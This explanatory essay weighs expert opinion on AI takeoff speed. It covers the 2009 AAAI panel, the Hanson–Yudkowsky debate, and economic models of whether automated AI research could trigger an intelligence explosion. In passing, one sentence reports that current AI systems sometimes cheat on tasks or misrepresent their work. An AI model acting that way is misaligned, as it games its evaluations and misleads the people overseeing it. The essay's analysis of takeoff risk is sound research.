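# How far to trust expert opinion on AI takeoff speed when the experts have not shown their reasoning

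## The 2009 panel on AI's future and the dispute over its verdict

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers use the term slightly differently, to mean how sharply progress would accelerate once AI systems do the research. The fastest scenario is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems and so compress years of progress into months or less. In slower scenarios, AI passes human ability over years or decades, and the rest of the economy has time to change along with it.

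The statistician I. J. Good set out the feedback argument in 1965. Suppose people build a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine can design a better one than its makers could. The better machine can design one that is better still, and so on. The argument leaves open how fast this happens. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the redesigns together take no more than two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth alone takes 512 years.

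Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, and few people have time to work the question through, so most of those who need a view on it borrow one from experts. Experts often give a verdict without the reasoning, and they can reach it in very different ways. One is a snap judgement, a quick overall verdict with no explicit parts, such as that takeoff probably will not happen because it sounds like science fiction. Another is a modular analysis, which splits the question into parts that people can argue, estimate and criticise separately. For takeoff, one part might be whether machines can do the work of AI researchers at all, and another how much each improvement helps with the next. The term "modular analysis" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI; forecasters usually call it decomposition.

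In November 2009 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over how far to trust the verdict of experts who have not broken the problem into parts, or have not shown that they did. Their test case was a panel of leading AI researchers that had just reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

### The panel and its interim report

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. On its page about the panel, AAAI asked the members to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to worries that people might lose control of such machines. It cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who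 had written that a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence advances beyond what humans can foresee, was unavoidable.

The panel had twenty-five members, including its co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Among the others were Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden, and even Yudkowsky called the members eminent in the dispute that followed. They talked by e-mail and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, and the chairs hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report.

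*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) is an interim report on the discussions of three subgroups. One considered the pace of AI, public fears about it, the control of intelligent systems, and the intelligence explosion. Another considered nearer-term problems such as privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and malware that can learn and reason. The third considered law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake and how people are affected by machines that imitate emotions they do not have. AAAI's page lists the group on nearer-term problems as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", while Horvitz and Selman call its subject "Shorter-Term Challenges". Their report contains no estimate of when machines might reach human level.

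The chairs report the panel's verdict on the intelligence explosion in part of one sentence. They write that participants reviewed earlier writings on the possibility that computers will one day design other computers that surpass them in intelligence. The participants felt "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and they also doubted a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The chairs give no vote, probability or range of views, so "overall" could mean near-unanimity or a comfortable majority with a few dissenters.

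No argument follows either. One panellist might have thought that machines will not match human designers for a very long time. Another might have expected machines to match them but then find each further gain harder than the last. A third might have accepted that machines would keep designing better machines, but slowly enough for everyone to adapt. All three beliefs are compatible with "overall skepticism", but they call for quite different preparations.

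In two other passages of the report, the panel proposed telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing with them "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". So the panel believed it had a rationale. This is some evidence that its members did more than trade impressions, because people seldom offer to publish reasons they know they lack. But the evidence is weak, because the panel recommended sharing its rationale and did not include it in the report.

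The other passage concerns the term "intelligence explosion" itself. Some panellists recommended more research to define it better and to distinguish classes of "such accelerating intelligences", and the chairs added that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely such things are. One can reasonably doubt an idea because it is vague, and the panellists who asked for a definition may not have been the firmest sceptics. Still, it is awkward that the panel judged an intelligence explosion unlikely when some of its own members thought nobody had yet properly defined it.

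Horvitz and Selman come closest to giving a reason for the panel's scepticism in their passage about Asilomar. They contrast the biologists of 1975, who met during a moratorium on their research and amid a rush of discoveries, with the field of AI, which had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists found somewhat disappointing. They offer this contrast to explain why the two meetings differed, not to support the scepticism. Even if the panellists had this reason in mind, it bears on only part of the question. Slow progress by human researchers is a reason to expect a long wait before machines can do AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about the pace once machines are doing that research.

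The panel promised a final report in its interim one, but there is no sign that it ever appeared. When a Springer collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, reprinted the interim report three years later, Horvitz and Selman (2012) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel had yet to issue the final report. In 2026, AAAI's page has the chairs' report, the slides of a briefing at a 2009 conference and a link to a *New York Times* article, but nothing later from the panel.

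Two replies accompanied the reprint. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, guessed that the panel's report reflected the field's disappointment that a breakthrough had not come, and he warned that dismissing human-level machine intelligence might prove a historic mistake. Vinge listed points on which he agreed with the panel but did not address its doubts about his singularity. Neither rebutted the panel's argument against an intelligence explosion, and it is hard to see how they could have, since the panel had not shown its reasoning.

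### The exchange on Less Wrong

Hanson and Yudkowsky knew each other's views well. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University with a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They had already debated takeoff at length on a blog they shared, in posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected as a book. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.)

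The new argument began on Less Wrong, a discussion site about rational thinking. On 11 November 2009, a member opened a thread, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, to collect questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. The thread drew more than 650 comments, according to the member's follow-up post, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky: Video Answers*.

Hanson asked why most academic experts in the relevant fields, having considered Yudkowsky's main arguments, did not accept his main claims. Yudkowsky disputed the premise, asking who apart from Hanson had considered them. Hanson said he had informally sampled people in AI and in the economics of long-run growth, that he did not want to name anyone based on private conversations, and that he would welcome a proper survey. Hanson, who went on to defend experts who do not show their reasoning, was thus relying on a sample he could not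 show. He also said that Yudkowsky could always set the bar for having "considered" the arguments high enough to leave as few qualified critics as he liked.

Hanson then brought up the AAAI panel. He said that some of its members had surely thought about the arguments to some degree, and that Yudkowsky could try to explain why they disagreed. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not looked closely at the panel's work. He assumed colleagues would have told him if it contained any analysis that was serious or new by their standards, and he felt little need to explain the opinions of people who had not read his writing.

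Someone asked Yudkowsky how many of his words a world-class AI expert would have to read before their disagreement called for an explanation. He replied that he would take notice if critics drew his feedback cycle of an intelligence explosion, then drew another and explained why it fitted the historical evidence equally well, whether or not they had ever read him. As an example he cited David Chalmers, a philosopher who had recently spoken on the subject at a conference, calling him "an outsider who wandered in and started doing a modular analysis of the issues". If Chalmers had reached different conclusions about takeoff, Yudkowsky thought, he would have deserved a serious reply, but only on the parts he had analysed. Yudkowsky expected "just snap consideration and snap judgment" by default from everyone else.

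Hanson replied by quoting the panel's account of its work. He argued that people who had reviewed the literature on computers designing better computers must surely have considered that the growth of intelligence might depend on its current level. Yudkowsky said that he saw no arguments listed. He granted that he might be wrong, since Horvitz at least was plainly capable, but said that experience had made him pessimistic. He was surprised that Hanson was so trusting, because Hanson was usually cynical about academics who have no status to gain by getting a question right and "every status incentive to dismiss the silly".

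Each of them was partly right. Hanson was right that sheer ignorance of the feedback mechanism cannot explain the verdict, since a group that reads I. J. Good has come across it. But working out whether the mechanism's gains grow or shrink from one round to the next takes much longer than imagining the mechanism, and Horvitz and Selman describe no such work.

In his next comment, Hanson asked how far Yudkowsky would take the demand that experts explain how they divided up a problem. He asked whether there is ever any point in listening to academics on "silly" topics, and whether one should ignore people who have not given such an explanation, however distinguished they are in neighbouring fields. He also asked whether having a modular analysis always makes someone the more reliable source.

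Yudkowsky did not answer yes to any of these. He retreated to a claim about how to spend one's time, saying that "on a purely pragmatic level" there was much to be said for the old scientific custom of making authorities show their work, even if ideally rational agents would do something else. If an expert presented an argument he had not considered, he would listen to it then. Until that happened, he saw no use in guessing who had an undisclosed deep analysis, since most people had none and those who did could present it. Hanson objected that his own research on disagreement, which Yudkowsky had once found interesting, implied that rational people should take the bare fact of disagreement seriously. Yudkowsky replied that the results (Aumann's agreement theorem and its relatives) concern ideal reasoners who know and respect one another's rationality, and that nothing like those conditions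 held between him and the panel.

This is a sensible rule for allotting attention, since a busy researcher can wait for arguments to arrive. But it doesn't help a third party, such as an official or funder who must act now, decide whether to give the panel's verdict any weight when the verdict is all they have from the panel.

Hanson then made the same demand of Yudkowsky, pointing out that he had not written up his key arguments in a compact form, in standard terminology, and sent them to standard journals. Yudkowsky had also not contacted anyone on the panel to ask for their reasons. To Hanson, this looked like a contest over status in which Yudkowsky would not go to the experts, they would certainly not come to him, and, since neither side spoke to the other, he could declare that they had no reasons worth hearing.

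Yudkowsky called this "slightly silly". He expected senior AI researchers to ignore him unless he made a huge effort, and probably even then. He said that if Horvitz asked, he would send him a book chapter he had written on AI risk and take the time to organise and summarise his blog posts on the subject. He mentioned that he had talked a little with Peter Norvig, a prominent AI researcher, though hardly at all about takeoff. Hanson had the stronger case on the second half of the charge. Yudkowsky did not claim to have tried to contact the panel. Getting a journal article past referees is slow, but a question to the panel would have taken one e-mail, and the chairs had put their addresses at the top of the interim report.

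Hanson and Yudkowsky clashed most sharply over expertise. Hanson thought it almost certain that world-class AI researchers knew something about the future of AI that Yudkowsky did not, and that it was hubris for Yudkowsky to call the topic his own field and treat them as outsiders. Yudkowsky agreed that they knew things he did not, but denied that this settled anything. He granted that Daphne Koller, a leading researcher on probabilistic models, surely knew more than he did about the future of those models, but his response was roughly "and so what?" Skill at building one kind of AI system need not carry over to judging what happens when AI systems take over the work of building AI. Hanson's position requires that some of it does, and neither man offered evidence on how much.

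Yudkowsky assumed by default that experts in narrow areas of AI had made snap judgements, but he called this assumption "unstable" and said he would drop it as soon as he saw an actual analysis. He applied it equally to enthusiasts who thought an intelligence explosion was imminent and benign and to those who mocked the idea. He added that people in this field talk complete nonsense by default, as he had in his own first years, so everyone had to show their work "or at least show that they did some work". The panel could have met that second, much lower standard with a page naming the step in Good's loop that its members doubted.

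Yudkowsky also applied this standard to criticism of Hanson's view. He recalled describing Hanson's view of takeoff to Peter Cheeseman, another AI researcher, who found it implausible. Yudkowsky said this reaction counted for nothing until Cheeseman had heard the arguments from Hanson himself.

Another commenter in the thread, timtyler, raised a problem that the two main speakers had passed over. He complained that the panel had presented no useful analysis, which made it hard to know the reasons for its views. He guessed that its members had really rejected the idea that an explosion starts suddenly, on the day someone invents a particular machine. He rejected that idea too, because he believed that an intelligence explosion was already growing gradually out of existing industries. If he guessed right, the panel and some believers in an intelligence explosion agreed more than either side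 realised, but nobody could tell without the definition that some panellists had asked for.

Another commenter applied Hanson's reasoning to his own support for cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Most biologists reject cryonics, but Hanson presumably does not think they have examined the case in detail. Most have never given it much thought, and the same might be true of AI researchers and the intelligence explosion. Hanson accepted cryonics as a fair example and agreed that contrarians are sometimes right, but said that observers, and contrarians with doubts, still need a way to tell when. A commenter going by komponisto suggested that observers should assess the arguments once a contrarian's connections with respectable institutions have shown that the arguments deserve a hearing. Hanson replied that working through the details is not feasible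 for most people.

He closed on the same theme by asking Yudkowsky to describe how the dispute looks to intelligent, neutral people who know only its outward features, namely each side's credentials and the effort each had put into the topic and into engaging the other. If such people ought to be much less confident than Yudkowsky was, he argued, Yudkowsky must believe he had information they lacked, for instance that his arguments were far more persuasive than they looked from outside. He asked why, in that case, outsiders had not seen the usual signs of a persuasive argument.

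### "Contrarian Excuses"

Hanson soon continued the argument on his own blog in a short post, *Contrarian Excuses*, which credits the dispute with Yudkowsky as its inspiration. He starts from the base rate that contrarian views are, on average, less accurate than standard ones. He argues that neutral outsiders should therefore give most contrarian views a lower probability than the standard view, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. A contrarian who wants more than that should point to some outward sign that tends to go with contrarians being right. Hanson says most instead offer one of four excuses.

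- **"They Laughed At Galileo Too."** Contrarians have sometimes turned out to be right.
- **"Standard Experts Are Biased."** The experts have motives or habits of mind that lead them astray. Hanson's retort is that at least as many biases plausibly afflict contrarians.
- **"We've More Detail Than Critics."** Only explicit, detailed argument should count. Advocates nearly always write more about their cause than critics write against it, so by this measure they win automatically.
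- **"Few Who Study Us Disagree."** Only people who have read most of the material are entitled to an opinion. Critics lose patience sooner than advocates do, and if some persevere and still disagree, the advocates can add more material or find fault with the critics' training.

Yudkowsky mostly did not rely on the excuse about Galileo. He cited a famous error, the physicist Lord Kelvin's dismissal of flying machines, to make a point about which kind of judgement deserves trust. As he told it, Kelvin relied on a bare sense of absurdity while the Wright brothers did calculations. Anyone can test the point on other cases, but the example is weak evidence because Yudkowsky chose it knowing how the story ended. To find out how often an expert's sense of absurdity misleads, one would also have to count the flying machines that sounded absurd and never flew.

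His remark about status incentives, on the other hand, plainly blames the experts' biases. He said what academics stood to gain by dismissing the idea, but not what he stood to gain by promoting it, though his institute depended on donations. This does little damage to his position, because if he withdrew the remark, the panel's report would still contain no argument.

Yudkowsky wanted to attend to people who set out their arguments, a rule that excludes any expert who thinks the subject not worth an afternoon. Hanson's description of advocates who never put their case into an accessible style fits the scattered blog posts well, but it overlooks the book chapter. Hanson also does not mention that a detailed case can have gaps that only a critic would think to look for. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a much later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection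 to the early case for fast takeoff. It contends that the arguments of the early and mid-2000s had significant gaps and that their proponents had not dealt with many possible counter-arguments. When other writers eventually published a case for slower takeoff, a number of people moved towards it. The post claims only that very high confidence in fast takeoff was unreasonable at the time, not that opinion has settled against it. If the post is right, the sceptics of 2009 could have been responding to real weaknesses that none of them had bothered to write down.

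The excuse that few who study the subject disagree describes only half of what Yudkowsky said. When he asked who besides Hanson had considered his arguments, and added that he set his bar high, he was choosing who could judge them. But his test for Chalmers did not require familiarity with Yudkowsky's writings, and someone could pass it while disagreeing with him. An outsider had apparently passed it in a single conference talk. Anyone who wants to keep asking experts for their reasoning should ask in that form, without requiring them to read the other side's collected works first.

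Hanson's list gives real reason to doubt Yudkowsky as a judge of his own case, but it doesn't show that the panel's scepticism rested on analysis. The positive case for siding with the panel rests on the base rate, and Hanson asserts that contrarian views do worse without counting cases. One reader replied with the example of plate tectonics, which was once a contrarian view. It is also uncertain which group of cases the panel's verdict belongs to. Standard views have a good record partly because many of them have been through long testing and open dispute, and an unargued opinion about an unprecedented event has not, even if experts hold it.

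### Outward signs, and a model of the judgement itself

Hanson had asked for outward signs that distinguish the contrarians who are right. Yudkowsky doubted that many exist, but he named one that impressed him: a field has ignored its own carefully gathered experimental evidence for decades in favour of something more intuitive. He added that he was not making this charge against AI research, so the sign he trusted most did not support his own position.

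Yudkowsky also suggested a statistical substitute. A survey would ask ten thousand educated people about a long list of contrarian opinions, including a few he considered correct beyond doubt, such as atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Researchers would then look at what else the people who got those right tend to believe. He knew of no such survey. The method also assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because someone has to decide which contrarian opinions are certainly correct. Readers immediately objected that many physicists who understand the mathematics reject many-worlds.

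A long comment in the *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* thread had meanwhile taken a more promising approach. The commenter granted, for the sake of argument, that the panel's verdict was a snap judgement, but pointed out that one can still give a modular, causal account of a snap judgement. Such an account would cover how the researchers already pictured a future machine's ability to plan, and how many of them knew of any published design that could reason about plans at the level of "build a machine to act for me". It would also cover which false promises in AI's past had made them wary, what rules of thumb they had adopted to avoid losing prestige over the next one, and whether those rules responded to the content of a claim or to the sort of person making it. Finally, it would establish whether the panellists held a spread of probabilities over takeoff speeds or just treated a default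 scenario as the forecast.

This gets past the stalemate by replacing the choice between deferring to the verdict and ignoring it with the question of what the panel was reacting to. A researcher who discounts any claim that resembles earlier overpromising about AI is making a snap judgement, but one that carries some information, since many of those earlier promises came to nothing. A researcher who discounts whatever novelists and futurists like to talk about is using a worse rule, because it would produce the same scepticism whether or not the feedback argument was sound.

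Horvitz and Selman introduce the topic as one of "concerns expressed by lay people", which science fiction has popularised for decades, and they attribute the radical views that the panel doubted to "futurists and science-fiction authors". Yet AAAI had directed the panel to Good, whom it described as a statistician, and it called Vinge a mathematician before it called him a novelist. The chairs' summary leaves out the scientists who supported the idea. This does not prove that the panellists judged the idea by who supported it, but it is what one would expect if they had.

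The commenter also wondered whether the chairs would have known if a few panel members found an intelligence explosion plausible, whether they would have felt any need to mention it, and whether the minority would have objected if they did not. The interim report allows for such a minority. The "overall" skepticism it describes could include some dissent, and somebody on the panel thought the intelligence explosion deserved a better definition and more technical work.

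## What a judgement of takeoff speed looks like when it is broken into parts

David Chalmers, the philosopher whose conference talk Yudkowsky had praised as a modular analysis, published his argument in 2010 as *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. His argument has three premises. The first is that people will build human-level AI before long. The second is that once they have, AI beyond human level will soon follow. The third is that once that exists, AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse will soon follow. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop, gets in the way.

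The last premise also depends on the claim that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers thought this claim was a promising one for critics to challenge, and he described how it might fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might produce a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each generation would improve on the last forever, but the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. If the AAAI panel believed something like this in 2009, its chairs could have explained it in two sentences.

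Yudkowsky took up the same claim in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long technical report that partly provided the write-up Hanson had asked him for. He called the quantity at issue the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking a machine can do after its thinking has gone into improving it. He looked for clues in human evolution, chess programs and the history of computer chips. He also proposed that each side write down the return curve it believed in and name the curves it thought history had ruled out. Economists have since given the curve a formula and tried to measure it.

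### A growing workforce and four frictions

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a current version of the breakdown. More than twenty people signed the paper, including Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 panel. Chan and colleagues set aside better chips, which take years to design and manufacture, and ask whether AI systems that do research and development (R&D) could speed up progress through software alone, meaning better algorithms, data, code and training methods on a roughly fixed stock of computers.

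The speed-up in their account comes from a growing workforce. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives twenty million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives two million to two hundred million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

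The systems must also be able to do the work. Chan and colleagues rely partly on companies' own figures. Anthropic, for example, reports that the share of its R&D that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate the recent trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and project that it will be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028. They call this extrapolation tentative and note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

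They weigh four frictions against the growing workforce: diminishing returns, limits on computing power ("compute") and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are. They rate the evidence on each friction, with separate ratings for compute and data.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | How Chan and colleagues rate the evidence |
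|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each improvement is harder to find than the last, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work | It suggests an explosion could happen anyway, but the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Compute | Researchers need computers to test their ideas | Mixed |
| Data | The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace beyond 2028 | It varies by field: AI can test its own work quickly in coding, much less so in biology |
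| Hard-to-automate tasks | People remain responsible for steps that hold up the rest | Indirect; it suggests an explosion could happen if automation advances fast enough |
| Slow processes | A large training run can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

### The feedback model

The verdict on diminishing returns rests on a model that economists of innovation commonly use. In terms of growth rates it fits on one line:

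g = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, for instance how much useful work a given computer can do with it, and g is the rate at which A grows. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, because researchers get in one another's way, doubling their number makes progress only 41 per cent faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

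While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Software then improves at a steady rate if the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour therefore equals λ/β. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research labour. Anyone with a record of both growth rates can estimate r. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides a yearly growth rate of 0.92 in the efficiency of AI systems by one of 0.86 in laboratory staff, and gets 1.07.

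Full automation ties labour to software. If software that is twice as good lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, L rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

g = constant · A^(λ−β)

Progress now speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of the software then doubles the workforce, which more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling. If r is below 1, the larger workforce doesn't fully make up for that difficulty, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate.

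The timing follows from the same formula. When A rises by 1 per cent, g rises by about λ−β per cent. Since A grows at rate g, g itself grows at rate (λ−β)·g. This is easier to follow with 1/g, which is proportional to the time software takes to double. It falls by the same amount every year, namely λ−β, from a starting value of 1/g₀, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. Progress is ten times as fast once 1/g has lost nine-tenths of its starting value, which takes

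t = 0.9 / ((λ−β) · g₀) years

After a further ninth of that time, 1/g reaches zero and the formula gives infinite growth. Chan and colleagues reject this as physically impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a limited speed. The formula can still be useful for the earlier part of the rise in growth.

### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

Suppose λ is 1 and software improves threefold a year, so g₀ is ln 3, or 1.10. The table shows how long a tenfold speed-up takes at several values of r, both in this case and for software that improves sixfold a year (g₀ = 1.79).

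| r | Software triples yearly | Software improves sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | never | never |
| 1.2 | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

Small disagreements about r matter most when r is close to 1. In the tripling case, lowering r from 1.9 to 1.5 adds about nine months, while lowering it from 1.2 to 1 makes a five-year wait infinite.

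The starting growth rate is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. For all the stages of building a model together, it lists estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would become ten times as fast after about 1.5 years, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In their supplementary material, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39, and software doubles every 4.5 months, or grows slightly more than sixfold a year. They add up the times for nine doublings, each taking 76 per cent as long as the one before, and get 17 months. With the same inputs, the formula above gives 15 months, a trivial difference that arises because the formula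 lets progress speed up within each doubling as well as between them.

Their value of λ matters more. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each newcomer made the others more productive. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning about duplicated work, and Tadepalli caps λ at 1 to allow for this. Two people who agree that r is 1.39 can still disagree about the speed-up, because the formula gives 21 months if λ is 1 and three and a half years if it is 0.5.

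In another respect, 1.5 years may be too long. The calculation starts from today's rate of progress, but if AI companies could replace thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones, progress would jump before the feedback loop had completed one cycle. A thousandfold increase in L multiplies g by about 32 even if λ is only 0.5, so progress could surge and then fade even with r below 1. Automating research task by task would spread this jump over a longer period, and a shortage of compute for experiments could make it smaller.

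The step from better software to more researchers also involves an assumption. The step is sound if the improvement lets models run on less compute, because halving the compute each copy needs lets the same computers run twice as many copies. But if the improvement is in training more capable models, someone has to decide how many extra researchers a more capable model equals. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional relationship and call this "potentially questionable". If L instead grew only with the square root of A, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

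### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues use figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals, the ranges in which they think r lies with 90 per cent probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. Even within that interval, if λ is 1 and software triples every year, a tenfold speed-up would take fourteen months at the top of the range and twelve and a half years at the bottom.

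Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield. That count misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and it can bias r in either direction.

A more serious difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software advances help mainly on very large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. An estimate that attributes all such progress to researchers will be too high for a future in which the stock of computers stays fixed. However, most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

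Chess programs offer a longer record, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that such frequent, regular data are rare in software research. In Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, the estimate of returns for computer chess is 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. If λ is 1 and software initially triples each year, a value of 0.83 would halve the rate of progress in about four and a half years. A sceptic can fairly cite chess, but it is a narrow problem, and its returns may differ from those in language model research.

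Tadepalli's own figure is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It draws mainly on the falling cost of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. Earlier estimates used the cost of training models instead. The rate at which efficiency improves is the least certain input, with existing estimates differing by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

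### Whether compute would hold researchers back

The one-line model leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. In a laboratory with a million automated researchers and the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for results. Or they might choose and design experiments so much better that they need fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into another number, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily a laboratory can use more of one in place of the other. If it is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If it is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 by a margin that depends on labour's share of research effort. If that share is two-thirds, for example, r has to exceed 1.5. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute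 caps research effort, and explosive growth requires each discovery to make the next one easier. If discoveries did that, a constant team of human researchers could set off an explosion unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimate of the elasticity uses figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 firm-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. Laboratories that can easily replace labour with compute should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. In the simplest version of the analysis they did, and the elasticity comes out at 2.58, well above 1.

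But experiments have also grown. If researchers can learn about the largest models only by running tests near that size, progress depends on how many such tests a laboratory can run, and each one now takes more compute. When Whitfill and Wu account for this, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

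The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 per cent of R&D compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the result, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort it, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

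There is some evidence that large experiments matter. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve such extrapolations.

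Even if compute puts a firm limit on how much AI labour can speed up software progress, that limit may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which compute and labour substitute poorly for each other (an elasticity of about 0.83), and finds that unlimited AI labour would still speed up software progress about thirtyfold. A thirtyfold limit would prevent endless acceleration but still allow years of progress in months, so someone who relies on the compute objection needs to say where the limit lies.

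### Tasks that resist automation and steps that take time

Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes a tenth of the usual time, and only reducing the share people do can shorten it further, because the AI's tasks already take no time. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore argues that the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

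Tadepalli adds this friction to the feedback model as a separate return. In this version, AI never takes over every research task, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough. It requires two returns to exceed 1, the one for efficiency already described and one for capability, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Both are needed because large numbers of cheap, mediocre AI researchers cannot make up for tasks that none of them can do.

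To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Given how working time divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of the length a system can manage automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of the published inputs. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

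Tadepalli had more evidence than Chan and colleagues. They cite a theoretical model in which rapid automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck from hard-to-automate tasks, and they say that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation. But Tadepalli's estimate rests on 96 tasks and assumes that length is what makes a task hard for AI. If AI struggles to choose worthwhile research questions for reasons unrelated to how long the choice takes, the estimate is too optimistic.

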